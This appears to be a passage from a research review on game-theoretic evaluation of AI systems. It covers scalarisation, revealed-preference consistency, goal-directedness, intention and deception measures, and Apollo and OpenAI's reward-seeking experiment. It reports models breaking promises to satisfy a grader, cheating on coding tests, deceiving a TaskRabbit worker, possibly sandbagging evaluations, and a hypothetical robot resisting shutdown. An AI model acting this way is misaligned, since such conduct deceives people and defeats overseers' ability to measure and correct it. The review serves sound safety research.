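Suppose agent A in the booking game also tries to save money, and the morning slot is cheaper. Each of A's payoffs is now a vector with one number for each objective. Below, the first number is the work A gets done (its payoff in the original game) and the second is the money it saves.

| A's payoffs | B books the morning | B books the evening |
|---|---|---|
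| A books the morning | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| A books the evening | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

To compare vectors, A needs a scalarisation, which is a rule that turns each vector into a single number called its utility. The simplest is a weighted sum. If A puts weight w on work and 1 − w on savings, and B books the morning, the morning is worth 3 − 2w to A and the evening is worth 3w, so the evening is better for A only if w is above 0.6.

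So if both agents book the morning, A's best-response gap depends on w. For the same behaviour, the gap is 2 if A cares only about work, as in the original game, 1 if w is 0.8, and 0 if w is 0.5.

An evaluator can identify some mistakes without knowing how a system weights its objectives. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If B books the evening, (4, 3) Pareto-dominates (0, 0), so A would be wrong to book the evening whatever its weights. If B books the morning, neither (1, 3) nor (3, 0) dominates the other, so the evaluator can't use this test to tell which A should choose. The test also assumes that the evaluator has listed every objective. If A were following a rule against morning bookings, booking the evening could make sense even when it leads to (0, 0).

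Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function (the rule that scores its outcomes) from its behaviour, have studied this problem for decades. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Ng and Russell, who introduced the field, with observing that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. A reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Two quite different rewards may also make the same actions optimal in the situations the researcher observed. More data helps only with this last problem, and not always. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with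 unlimited data.

Mistakes make the problem worse, because a sloppy agent that cares a lot can make the same choices as a careful agent that cares less. In the quantal response formula, only the product of λ and the payoffs matters, so a player with λ = 2 picks an action that is half a point better exactly as often as a player with λ = 1 picks one that is a full point better. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by estimating only the ratios between weights, which the data can determine. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences and errors together, which requires choices from fifteen different tests because no single test determines all the preferences.

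An evaluator does not always need the exact weights, though. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the ambiguity is harmless if every plausible reward function leads to the same outcome in the given application. For example, an evaluator might be confident that A's weight on work is between 0.7 and 0.9. A's morning booking is a mistake at every weight in that range, with a gap between 0.5 and 1.5. A developer could apply a threshold to the smallest gap in the range, here 0.5, but the smallest gap will often be zero when a system has several objectives and the evaluator knows little about their weights.

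### Averaging before or after

Weighted sums are convenient but do not suit every objective. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must reach a minimum on one objective and gets no utility if it falls short. Many of a language model's rules probably work more like such a minimum than like a weight.

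When utility is not a weighted sum of the objectives, it matters whether utility is calculated before or after averaging the outcomes. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) describes a commuter who wants both speed and comfort, and whose utility is the two scores multiplied together. The commuter gets (0, 2) on one day and (2, 0) on the next. Each day has a utility of 0, so the average utility is 0. But the average outcome is (1, 1), which has a utility of 1.

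According to Rădulescu and colleagues, averaging the utilities of individual plays is right when each play matters to the user, and taking the utility of the average payoff is right when the user cares about the average over many plays. A language model might need both, because its operator probably cares about average running costs, but a rule against revealing passwords applies to every conversation.

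The choice between them decides whether a Nash equilibrium has to exist. If agents maximise the average of their utilities, the evaluator can replace each vector with its utility and obtain an ordinary game, which always has an equilibrium. If they maximise the utility of the average, there may be none. Rădulescu and colleagues prove this with a game of three actions each, and it also works in their smaller version, where both agents receive the same vector:

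| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays L | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1 plays R | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

Agent 1's utility is the sum of the squares of the two numbers, which is highest when they are as unequal as possible. Agent 2's utility is their product, which is highest when they are equal. Agent 2 can respond to any mixture of L and R with the opposite mixture, which brings the average to exactly (2, 2). But agent 1 can then always play L or always play R and make the average at least as unequal as (3, 1) or (1, 3), so at least one agent can always do better by changing its strategy.

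This undermines the best-response gap as a score, because the agents' gaps can no longer add up to zero. The smallest possible sum here is 1, which the agents reach if agent 1 always plays L and agent 2 mixes evenly. A developer who treated any sum above 0.5 as poor play would fail every pair of agents, including those that reach this minimum.

Some conditions rule this out. With weighted sums, the two orders of calculation always agree. Ropke and colleagues prove that an equilibrium also exists under the utility of the average if every agent's utility is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that a blend of two outcomes is never worse than the worse of the two. Agent 1's utility is not quasiconcave, since it values (4, 0) and (0, 4) at 16 each but their even blend at only 8.

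Even when equilibria exist, averaging and applying the utility function in the wrong order can hide a mistake. In another of Ropke and colleagues' examples, an athlete shares a small gym with a neighbour who always runs. Running gives the athlete (4, 1) in fitness and strength, and lifting weights gives (1, 4). The athlete's utility is the product of the two, so either session has a utility of 4. But the athlete cares about the long-run average, and alternating evenly between the two gives (2.5, 2.5), which has a utility of 6.25. Running every day therefore has a gap of 2.25, but an evaluator who averaged the utilities of the sessions would find no gap.

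### Consistency without assumed weights

Economists can avoid guessing the weights by asking whether there is any utility function for which an agent's choices are best, rather than whether they are best for a particular one. The method is called revealed preference because it infers what an agent prefers from what it buys when it could have afforded something else.

Suppose an agent buys two goods. When their prices are 1 and 2, it buys one unit of the first and two of the second, written (1, 2), and spends 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. It could have bought (2, 1) for 4, so it seems to prefer (1, 2). When the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (2, 1) for 5, although (1, 2) would have cost 4, so now it seems to prefer (2, 1). If the agent always prefers more of each good, no utility function is consistent with both purchases.

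The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids such contradictions. If an agent's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of purchases, that it likes bundle x at least as much as bundle y, it must never buy y when x is strictly cheaper. By Afriat's theorem, a set of choices fits a continuous, concave and increasing utility function exactly when it satisfies this axiom.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how inconsistent the agent's choices are. When checking what the agent could have afforded, the evaluator shrinks every budget to the same fraction of its size, and finds the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each budget was 5 and the rejected bundle cost 4. At a fraction of 0.8, the budget is also 4, so the rejected bundle is no longer strictly cheaper. The index is therefore 0.8, which means the agent wasted up to 20% of its money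 by being inconsistent.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 even though the axiom fails, if a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget. For example, if the first pair of prices were 1 and 1, both bundles would cost 3. The agent would still contradict itself, but shrinking the budgets by any amount would remove the contradiction.

### Language models as shoppers

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. Depending on the setting, the two goods were a pair of risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for another person, or meat and tomatoes. Over 100 repetitions, the average index was between 0.997 and 0.999 in all four settings, compared with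 0.963 to 0.985 for people given the same tasks in the same wording. Of simulated shoppers who chose at random, 99.9% broke the axiom, so the high scores were not due to the test being too easy.

The result depended on the wording. The researchers originally stated prices as the number of units one point would buy. When they instead stated how many points one unit would cost, the average index fell to about 0.9 in three settings and to 0.698 in the choice between oneself and another person, even though the options were the same. Offering a list of 11 options instead of a free choice also lowered the index, to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's consistency fell too, but by less.

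Two years later, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with larger models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average consistency scores between 0.994 and 1.000, near the top of the scale. A list of options lowered the scores of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but not those of the larger ones. Assigning the models a persona, such as an occupation, changed their preferences in other economic games but had no significant effect on how consistently they chose in these tasks. An evaluator therefore has to keep the persona fixed within a test, or the model may look inconsistent only because its persona changed.

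*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results still depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter. Even if they did not, an index on which 2025 models already score 0.99 leaves little room to set a threshold.

### A price on everything

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models value across a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, then fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average utility and a spread. The further apart two averages are, compared with the spreads, the more reliably the language model should choose the outcome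 with the higher average.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. Preferences among three outcomes form a cycle when a model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

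Most strikingly, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers calculated this exchange rate from the model's answers to many comparisons. They fitted a curve for each country, U = a ln(N) + b, where U is utility and N is the number of lives, then found the numbers of lives at which the two curves gave equal utility. If two countries have the same slope a, a tenfold exchange rate requires a difference in b of only 2.3a. When a model's answers depend little on the number of lives, a is small, and a slight preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate.

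*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral middle, and it chose the middle in 100% of comparisons. On a four-point scale without a middle, a ranking of countries returned. These rating scales differ from the original method, and forced choices alone do not create a ranking, since a model that always answered "A" when indifferent would show no preference between countries once the order was reversed. The original study therefore probably detected a real leaning. But because that leaning disappears when the model can express indifference, it is poor evidence that the model would sacrifice ten people for one.

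*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such preferences affect anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman first reproduced the consistent rankings in seven models, with fitted utilities that predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. If the models worked towards what they preferred, they should have written better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly. Judges who could not see the prize chose those entries 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

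The models could write better when prompted to make an effort, and judges preferred the result in 76.8% of comparisons. The prize could also affect quality, because models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something generally harmful. The utilities may therefore summarise how a model answers questions about preferences without measuring what it will work for, which is what a game-theoretic test has to measure.

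A better test gives the choice consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Models tended to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Several also strongly favoured options because of their position, which the researchers had to correct for. These preferences could interfere with tests of strategy. For example, a model might cut its reasoning short in a tedious game of several hundred identical rounds and get a low score that is a poor measure of its ability.

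A model acting for someone else also has to estimate that person's weights, which adds further uncertainty. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items and to swap one item for another. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment for the swap, but no single utility function fitted the answers well. A model with this problem could make contradictory moves in a negotiation even if it reasoned perfectly about the other side.

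### Assigning the weights

An evaluator who cannot discover how a system weights its objectives can state the overall objective, including the weights, then vary the weights and check whether the system's choices change as they should. If the overall objective is a weighted sum, raising the weight on one objective while lowering all the others by the same proportion should never make a good decision-maker do worse on that objective. The evaluator can often also calculate the exact weights at which the choice should change.

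Yamin and colleagues did this with medical diagnosis. A model read a patient's details and diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. If we ignore deferral and assume that missing an illness is r times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + r). That cut-off is 50% for r = 1, 20% for r = 4 and 10% for r = 9. The researchers also asked each model separately how likely the illness was. They needed these estimates to distinguish a model that rated the illness likely from one that rated it unlikely but diagnosed it anyway because it treated a miss as much worse than a false alarm.

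They then gave the models various sets of costs and estimated which costs would best explain the resulting decisions. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little and others too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The costs the models reported using explained their decisions less well than the estimates did. With high reasoning, GPT-5's reported costs matched 58% of its ordinary decisions, while the costs estimated from its behaviour matched 75%. With minimal reasoning, the figures were 24% and 82%.

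Instructions in words can be even cruder. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), agents chose between a safe payment and a gamble whose prize varied. The two options were worth the same on average when the prize was 100 tokens. By default, the agents switched to the gamble at a prize of about 125. When the prompt described them as risk-taking, they switched at 20, where the gamble was worth much less on average than the safe payment. Putting numbers in the prompt does not necessarily make control more precise. *MATO* (2026), which presents a competing method, varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and found that models prompted with the weights produced poorly spread trade-offs between the two.

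A model may therefore fail a test with assigned weights because it did not adopt them, rather than because it cannot reason about other agents. An evaluator can distinguish these causes by running the booking game with B's original payoffs, so that B should book the morning, and again with B's payoffs for the two slots swapped, so that B should book the evening.

| Weight on work | Best reply when B prefers the morning | Best reply when B prefers the evening |
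|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Morning | Morning |
| 0.8 | Evening | Morning |

Comparing replies down the first column of replies tests whether A has adopted the weights, and comparing them across the bottom row tests whether A responds to B's incentives. The top row tests neither, because at a weight of 0.4 a perfect strategist books the morning every time. If an evaluator ran the paired-games test without knowing that the system gave weight to costs, they would see no response to B and might wrongly conclude that the system could not model other agents.

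A test that assigns weights to a system's objectives measures capability. It doesn't show which weights the system would use if nobody supplied any, which a developer worried about propensity wants to know.

### Points against harms

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure the trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically in language models and other agents. As *AI Deception* (2023) describes it, an agent plays through a text-based story, choosing at each step from a menu of actions, some of them unethical. It earns a reward for achieving goals in the story. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with no ethical constraints achieved the most but also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off.

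Each agent in effect receives two scores, one for reward and one for ethical conduct. If one agent earns more reward than another and also behaves more ethically, it does better overall however the two scores are weighted. If it earns more but behaves less ethically, the scores alone cannot show whether the other agent was less capable or more scrupulous. Since the unconstrained agents earned more, comparing an agent's reward with and without an instruction to ignore ethics would help to distinguish between these explanations.

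More recent tests study the same trade-off with different designs. The Vending-Bench simulations, in which models fixed prices with their rivals, use an open-ended business instead of a set list of actions. That is closer to what a deployed agent might do, but it is harder to score because nobody has labelled every possible action in advance. Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis task has only three actions and exact costs, so it can measure how far a model's trade-off is from the one it was supposed to make.

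### Coherent but not strategic

A system can pass every consistency test without any strategic ability. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, no other agent acts. When the model divides money between itself and another person, that person only receives it. A program that spent half its points on each good, whatever the prices, would get a perfect consistency index, because it would behave like a shopper whose utility is the two quantities multiplied together. It would also buy less of a good as its price rose. The preferences fitted to GPT-3.5's choices imply that it went further and moved spending towards the cheaper good, but the index does not measure this difference.

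A system that reasons strategically can also appear to have inconsistent preferences. In the paired-games test, Row's payoffs are the same in both games. A Row player that predicts Column's choice switches from U to D, while one that ignores Column plays D both times. Someone who looked only at Row's payoffs and choices would conclude that the strategic player had reversed its preference and that the other player was perfectly consistent.

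To avoid this error, an evaluator needs to know what the system expected Column to do. Asking for the probability separately, as Yamin and colleagues did, would work here too if the system reports its expectations accurately. They found that adding random errors to the reported probabilities hardly changed their estimates. But deliberate misreporting would not be random, and a threshold for subterfuge has to work on systems that might do it.

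## Behavioural criteria based on goals, intentions and deception

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on "goal-directed operation" and "subterfuge". Payoffs and best responses do not define either term, but a group of researchers, mostly at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, has tried to define the ideas behind them just as exactly. A system is goal-directed to the extent that pursuing a goal explains its behaviour, or that it uses its abilities to pursue one. It intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for acting. It deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not believe itself.

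A bluff in poker involves goals, intentions and deception. Suppose the pot holds 2 chips, and a player is equally likely to have a strong hand, which always wins, or a weak one, which always loses. The player can bet 2 chips or check, which means comparing hands without a bet. If the player bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. In equilibrium, the player bets every strong hand and half the weak ones, and the opponent calls half the time.

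Any useful definition must also handle two cases that resemble a bluff. In an honest error, the player mistakes a weak hand for a strong one and bets. In a role-played lie, a user asks a language model to write lines for a character who lies about her cards.

### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base a measure on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

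To get a prediction from a goal, they write the goal as a utility function U and assume as little else as possible. For each level of average utility that the system could reach, they take the most random behaviour that reaches it. With a single decision, this leads back to the quantal response formula, with β in place of λ. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/n)],

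where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

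Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because β halves to compensate. The score is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten choices between two actions, so any cut-off would have to be set as a share of the maximum for each task.

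The measure can detect bluffing against a weak opponent but misses it against a perfect one. If the opponent is treated as a fixed part of the environment and plays its equilibrium strategy, a weak hand earns 0 on average whether the player bluffs or checks. The goal of winning chips therefore predicts nothing about that decision, although it correctly predicts a bet with strong hands. Over both kinds of hand, a player who bluffs at the equilibrium rate scores 0.35, the same as one who never bluffs. If the opponent instead called only a quarter of the time, bluffing every weak hand would be best, and a player who did so would score 0.69, while one who never bluffed would score about 0.05.

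Honest errors lower the goal-directedness score unless the evaluator accounts for them. A mouse that always wants cheese but smells it on the wrong side 20% of the time behaves exactly like one that always smells it correctly but wants it less, and both score 0.19. If the evaluator models what the mouse smelled instead of where the cheese was, the first mouse scores 0.69. In the role-played lie, a user who knows that the story is fiction will not change her beliefs about any real cards, so the model has no goal-directedness towards misleading her, though it may have a lot towards writing the scene she asked for.

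When the evaluator does not know a system's goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a set of possible utility functions. Adding functions to the set can never lower this score. A set large enough to contain a goal for every possible behaviour would give the maximum score to any system that behaves predictably, so the evaluator has to limit the set beforehand.

### Goals that put ability to use

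A system can score poorly on MEG because it is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, remove this effect by comparing a model with what it could have achieved:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to stack the two tallest of several blocks. Two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average. Given how well the model can measure blocks, it should build a 17 cm tower, but it builds a 16 cm one. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that is much worse at measuring could still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

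The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, a model could measure blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made the same errors and always picked the two blocks it thought tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with a 20% chance that an action went wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

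Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead with one measurement of each. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model as well as the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully.

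These models are old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. The score also assumes that models try hard on the separate parts. If the model in the example had measured carelessly there too, its estimated best might have been 16 cm instead of 17, and it would have scored a perfect 1. A model that underperformed on purpose could get the same score.

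For poker, an evaluator could test separately whether a model can read its cards, estimate how often the opponent folds and calculate the value of a bet. The evaluator would not penalise a model for betting on cards it misread, but would deduct points if it could calculate the value of a bluff and never bluffed. Because the score covers only the goal in the prompt, a model might lose these points for having scruples about bluffing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) supplements behavioural evaluation with probes for goal-related information in a model's internal activations. The agent in that study coped well when the researchers changed the task without making it harder, but irrelevant goal-like cues affected it.

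### Intention as a reason for acting

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, which he knew would happen but did not intend. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) explain the difference between knowing and intending by asking what Bob would have done if the effect had been guaranteed anyway. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurance money were coming regardless, but he would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway.

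An agent that takes action a intends outcome o if there is some alternative a′ for which

average utility of a ≤ average utility of a′ when o is guaranteed.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to satisfy the condition together, but require the set to be as small as possible to exclude side effects. Steps towards a goal also count as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were going to stay on anyway. This criterion is close to what the safety policies call instrumental reasoning, but much more exact.

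The definition handles the poker cases well. A bluff with a weak hand earns 0 on average against the equilibrium opponent, but checking would earn 2 if the opponent were certain to fold anyway, so the player intends the fold. A bet with a strong hand earns 3 on average, which is more than the 2 from checking, so the player does not intend the fold. A player who misreads a weak hand as strong does not intend the fold either, even though it makes the same bet as a bluffer and may win the same pot. The bluffer and the mistaken player differ in what they believe about their hands, which an evaluator cannot see directly.

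Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that does not require knowing an agent's beliefs or utilities. The evaluator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always behaves optimally, whatever the evaluator changes, and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

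In CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level, one trained agent kept running to the right even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level once it had a coin in front of it, so it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues tried the same test on GPT-4. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and the model told them to call an ambulance. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already coming, the model gave advice about aspirin instead, which is evidence that it had intended to get the user help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but kept steering it if the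 user said "apple".

In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. This is awkward for the behavioural definition, which, read literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the instructions were for, or changed the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Adding words to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can change other things too, so a control sentence of similar content would help, just as the paired-games test needs a control pair. The tests were also single demonstrations, so they illustrate the method but do not give a rate.

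### Deception as an intended false belief

Ward and other colleagues had defined deception in the same framework a year earlier. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, agent S deceives agent T about a statement if it meets three conditions:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the statement, and it is false.
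- S does not believe the statement.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. T believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the statement was false. The formal definition of deception therefore requires S to intend T's decision, although the ordinary idea of deception requires S to intend T's false belief.

In the poker game, an opponent who folds to a bluff acts as though it had seen that the player's hand was strong, and would have called if it had seen a weak one. The player intended the fold and does not believe that its own hand is strong, so this is deception. If the opponent calls, it does not hold the false belief, and the bluff is only attempted deception. An evaluator testing whether a system tries to deceive people would have to count failed attempts separately.

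This notion of belief is cruder than the ordinary one. In equilibrium, a third of the player's bets are bluffs, and an opponent who folds to a bluff can know this. Under the definition, the opponent still has a false belief, because it acted as though the hand were strong. This may be the right definition for people overseeing an AI system, because a harmful change gets through if a reviewer approves it, even if the reviewer thought it had a one-in-three chance of being harmful.

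| Criterion | Bluff with a weak hand | Honest error | Role-played lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness (MEG) | Depends on the opponent; zero against equilibrium play | Low, unless the evaluator models what the player saw | None towards misleading a reader who knows it is fiction |
| Goal-directedness (share of ability used) | High if bluffing pays and the model bluffs | Not reduced by poor card reading | High if the model writes as well as it can |
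| Intention | To make the opponent fold | To make the opponent call | To give the user the scene |
| Deception | Yes, if the opponent folds | No, because the player believes its hand is strong | No, because the user has no false belief |

The last column changes if the conversation includes someone else who doesn't know about the game. A model that plays a liar in a message to a real stranger can meet all three conditions, even though it was following instructions.

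Sahbane and colleagues also trained a simple agent in two signalling games. In one, a defender is weak 10% of the time and prefers to retreat when weak, but an attacker who sees a retreat will attack. Without a safeguard, the agent learned to stand its ground even when weak. One safeguard removed any incentive to influence the attacker, and the agent became honest. In the other game, influencing the other player was the only way to earn anything, so an agent with this safeguard learned nothing. A second safeguard rejected any new strategy that met the definition of deception. With this check, the agent found the best honest strategy in both games. The check worked because the games were small enough for the researchers to try every situation.

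### Changing one belief and holding the rest fixed

In many of these tests, the evaluator holds the task fixed, changes one belief or incentive, and checks whether behaviour changes in response. The paired-games test changes another player's payoffs, the test for intention guarantees an outcome, and the test for belief changes what an agent has seen. The largest experiment of this kind changed what language models believed about the process that graded them.

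In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The two tendencies produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, had to create conditions in which the behaviour would differ.

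They did so by training models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain style of code and users who preferred the opposite style. A second copy of the same model was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style it has learned the grader rewards, the two will write differently, and the size of the difference measures how far the grader's preference outweighs the users'. The documents did not show AI models following anyone's preference, because the models being trained might have imitated those examples.

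The test had to set the grader's preference against another party's. In early trials, the researchers changed one party's preference at a time, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership followed whatever preference the documents described. For example, when the documents said that a fictional EU law required a certain style, the model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law. Putting the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

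The style choices were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. They first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each of which they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

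They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each other party grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets.

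The promise task also allowed a higher-stakes test. In this task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. This time, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the job while leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Share of runs with a broken promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
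| Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

With about 300 runs in each condition, chance cannot explain the growth in the gap. The researchers prefer to compare odds because percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100. The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise in close to 87% of runs before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader valued honesty made it mostly honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

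Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation. On short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Nobody had trained these models on the grader's preferences in the documents, so the method seems to detect a general tendency.

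The o3 evidence comes from only one training run, and no user ever had access to these checkpoints. Further training produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs. One party's documents may also be more convincing than another's, which would bias the size of a gap but not its growth between checkpoints. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked, so finding no gap in another model could mean that it did not come to believe the documents.

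The gap in this experiment is better evidence about what a model treats as its objective than about how well it reasons about other agents. The model reacts to what another party wants, which resembles other-responsiveness. But if the model's objective is reward, changing the grader's wishes changes the model's own payoffs, and even a player that ignores everyone else would respond. The gap is useful for the problem of unknown weights because an evaluator who finds a large one has learned that the grader's approval belongs in the model's payoff table.

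### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught chimpanzees and gorillas to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and his colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangers such as scheming, and they don't dismiss the risk.

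They object to the use of anecdotes as evidence. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, described how the model pretended to be blind to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who retold the story often left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies have weak controls. They point to an experiment in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, as one would expect from a model that follows instructions. In other studies, a frightening story makes an ordinary result look sinister. A model told both to finish some maths problems and to let itself be shut down may waver between the two, as might a model given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. They suggest also running a harmless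 version of the test for comparison.

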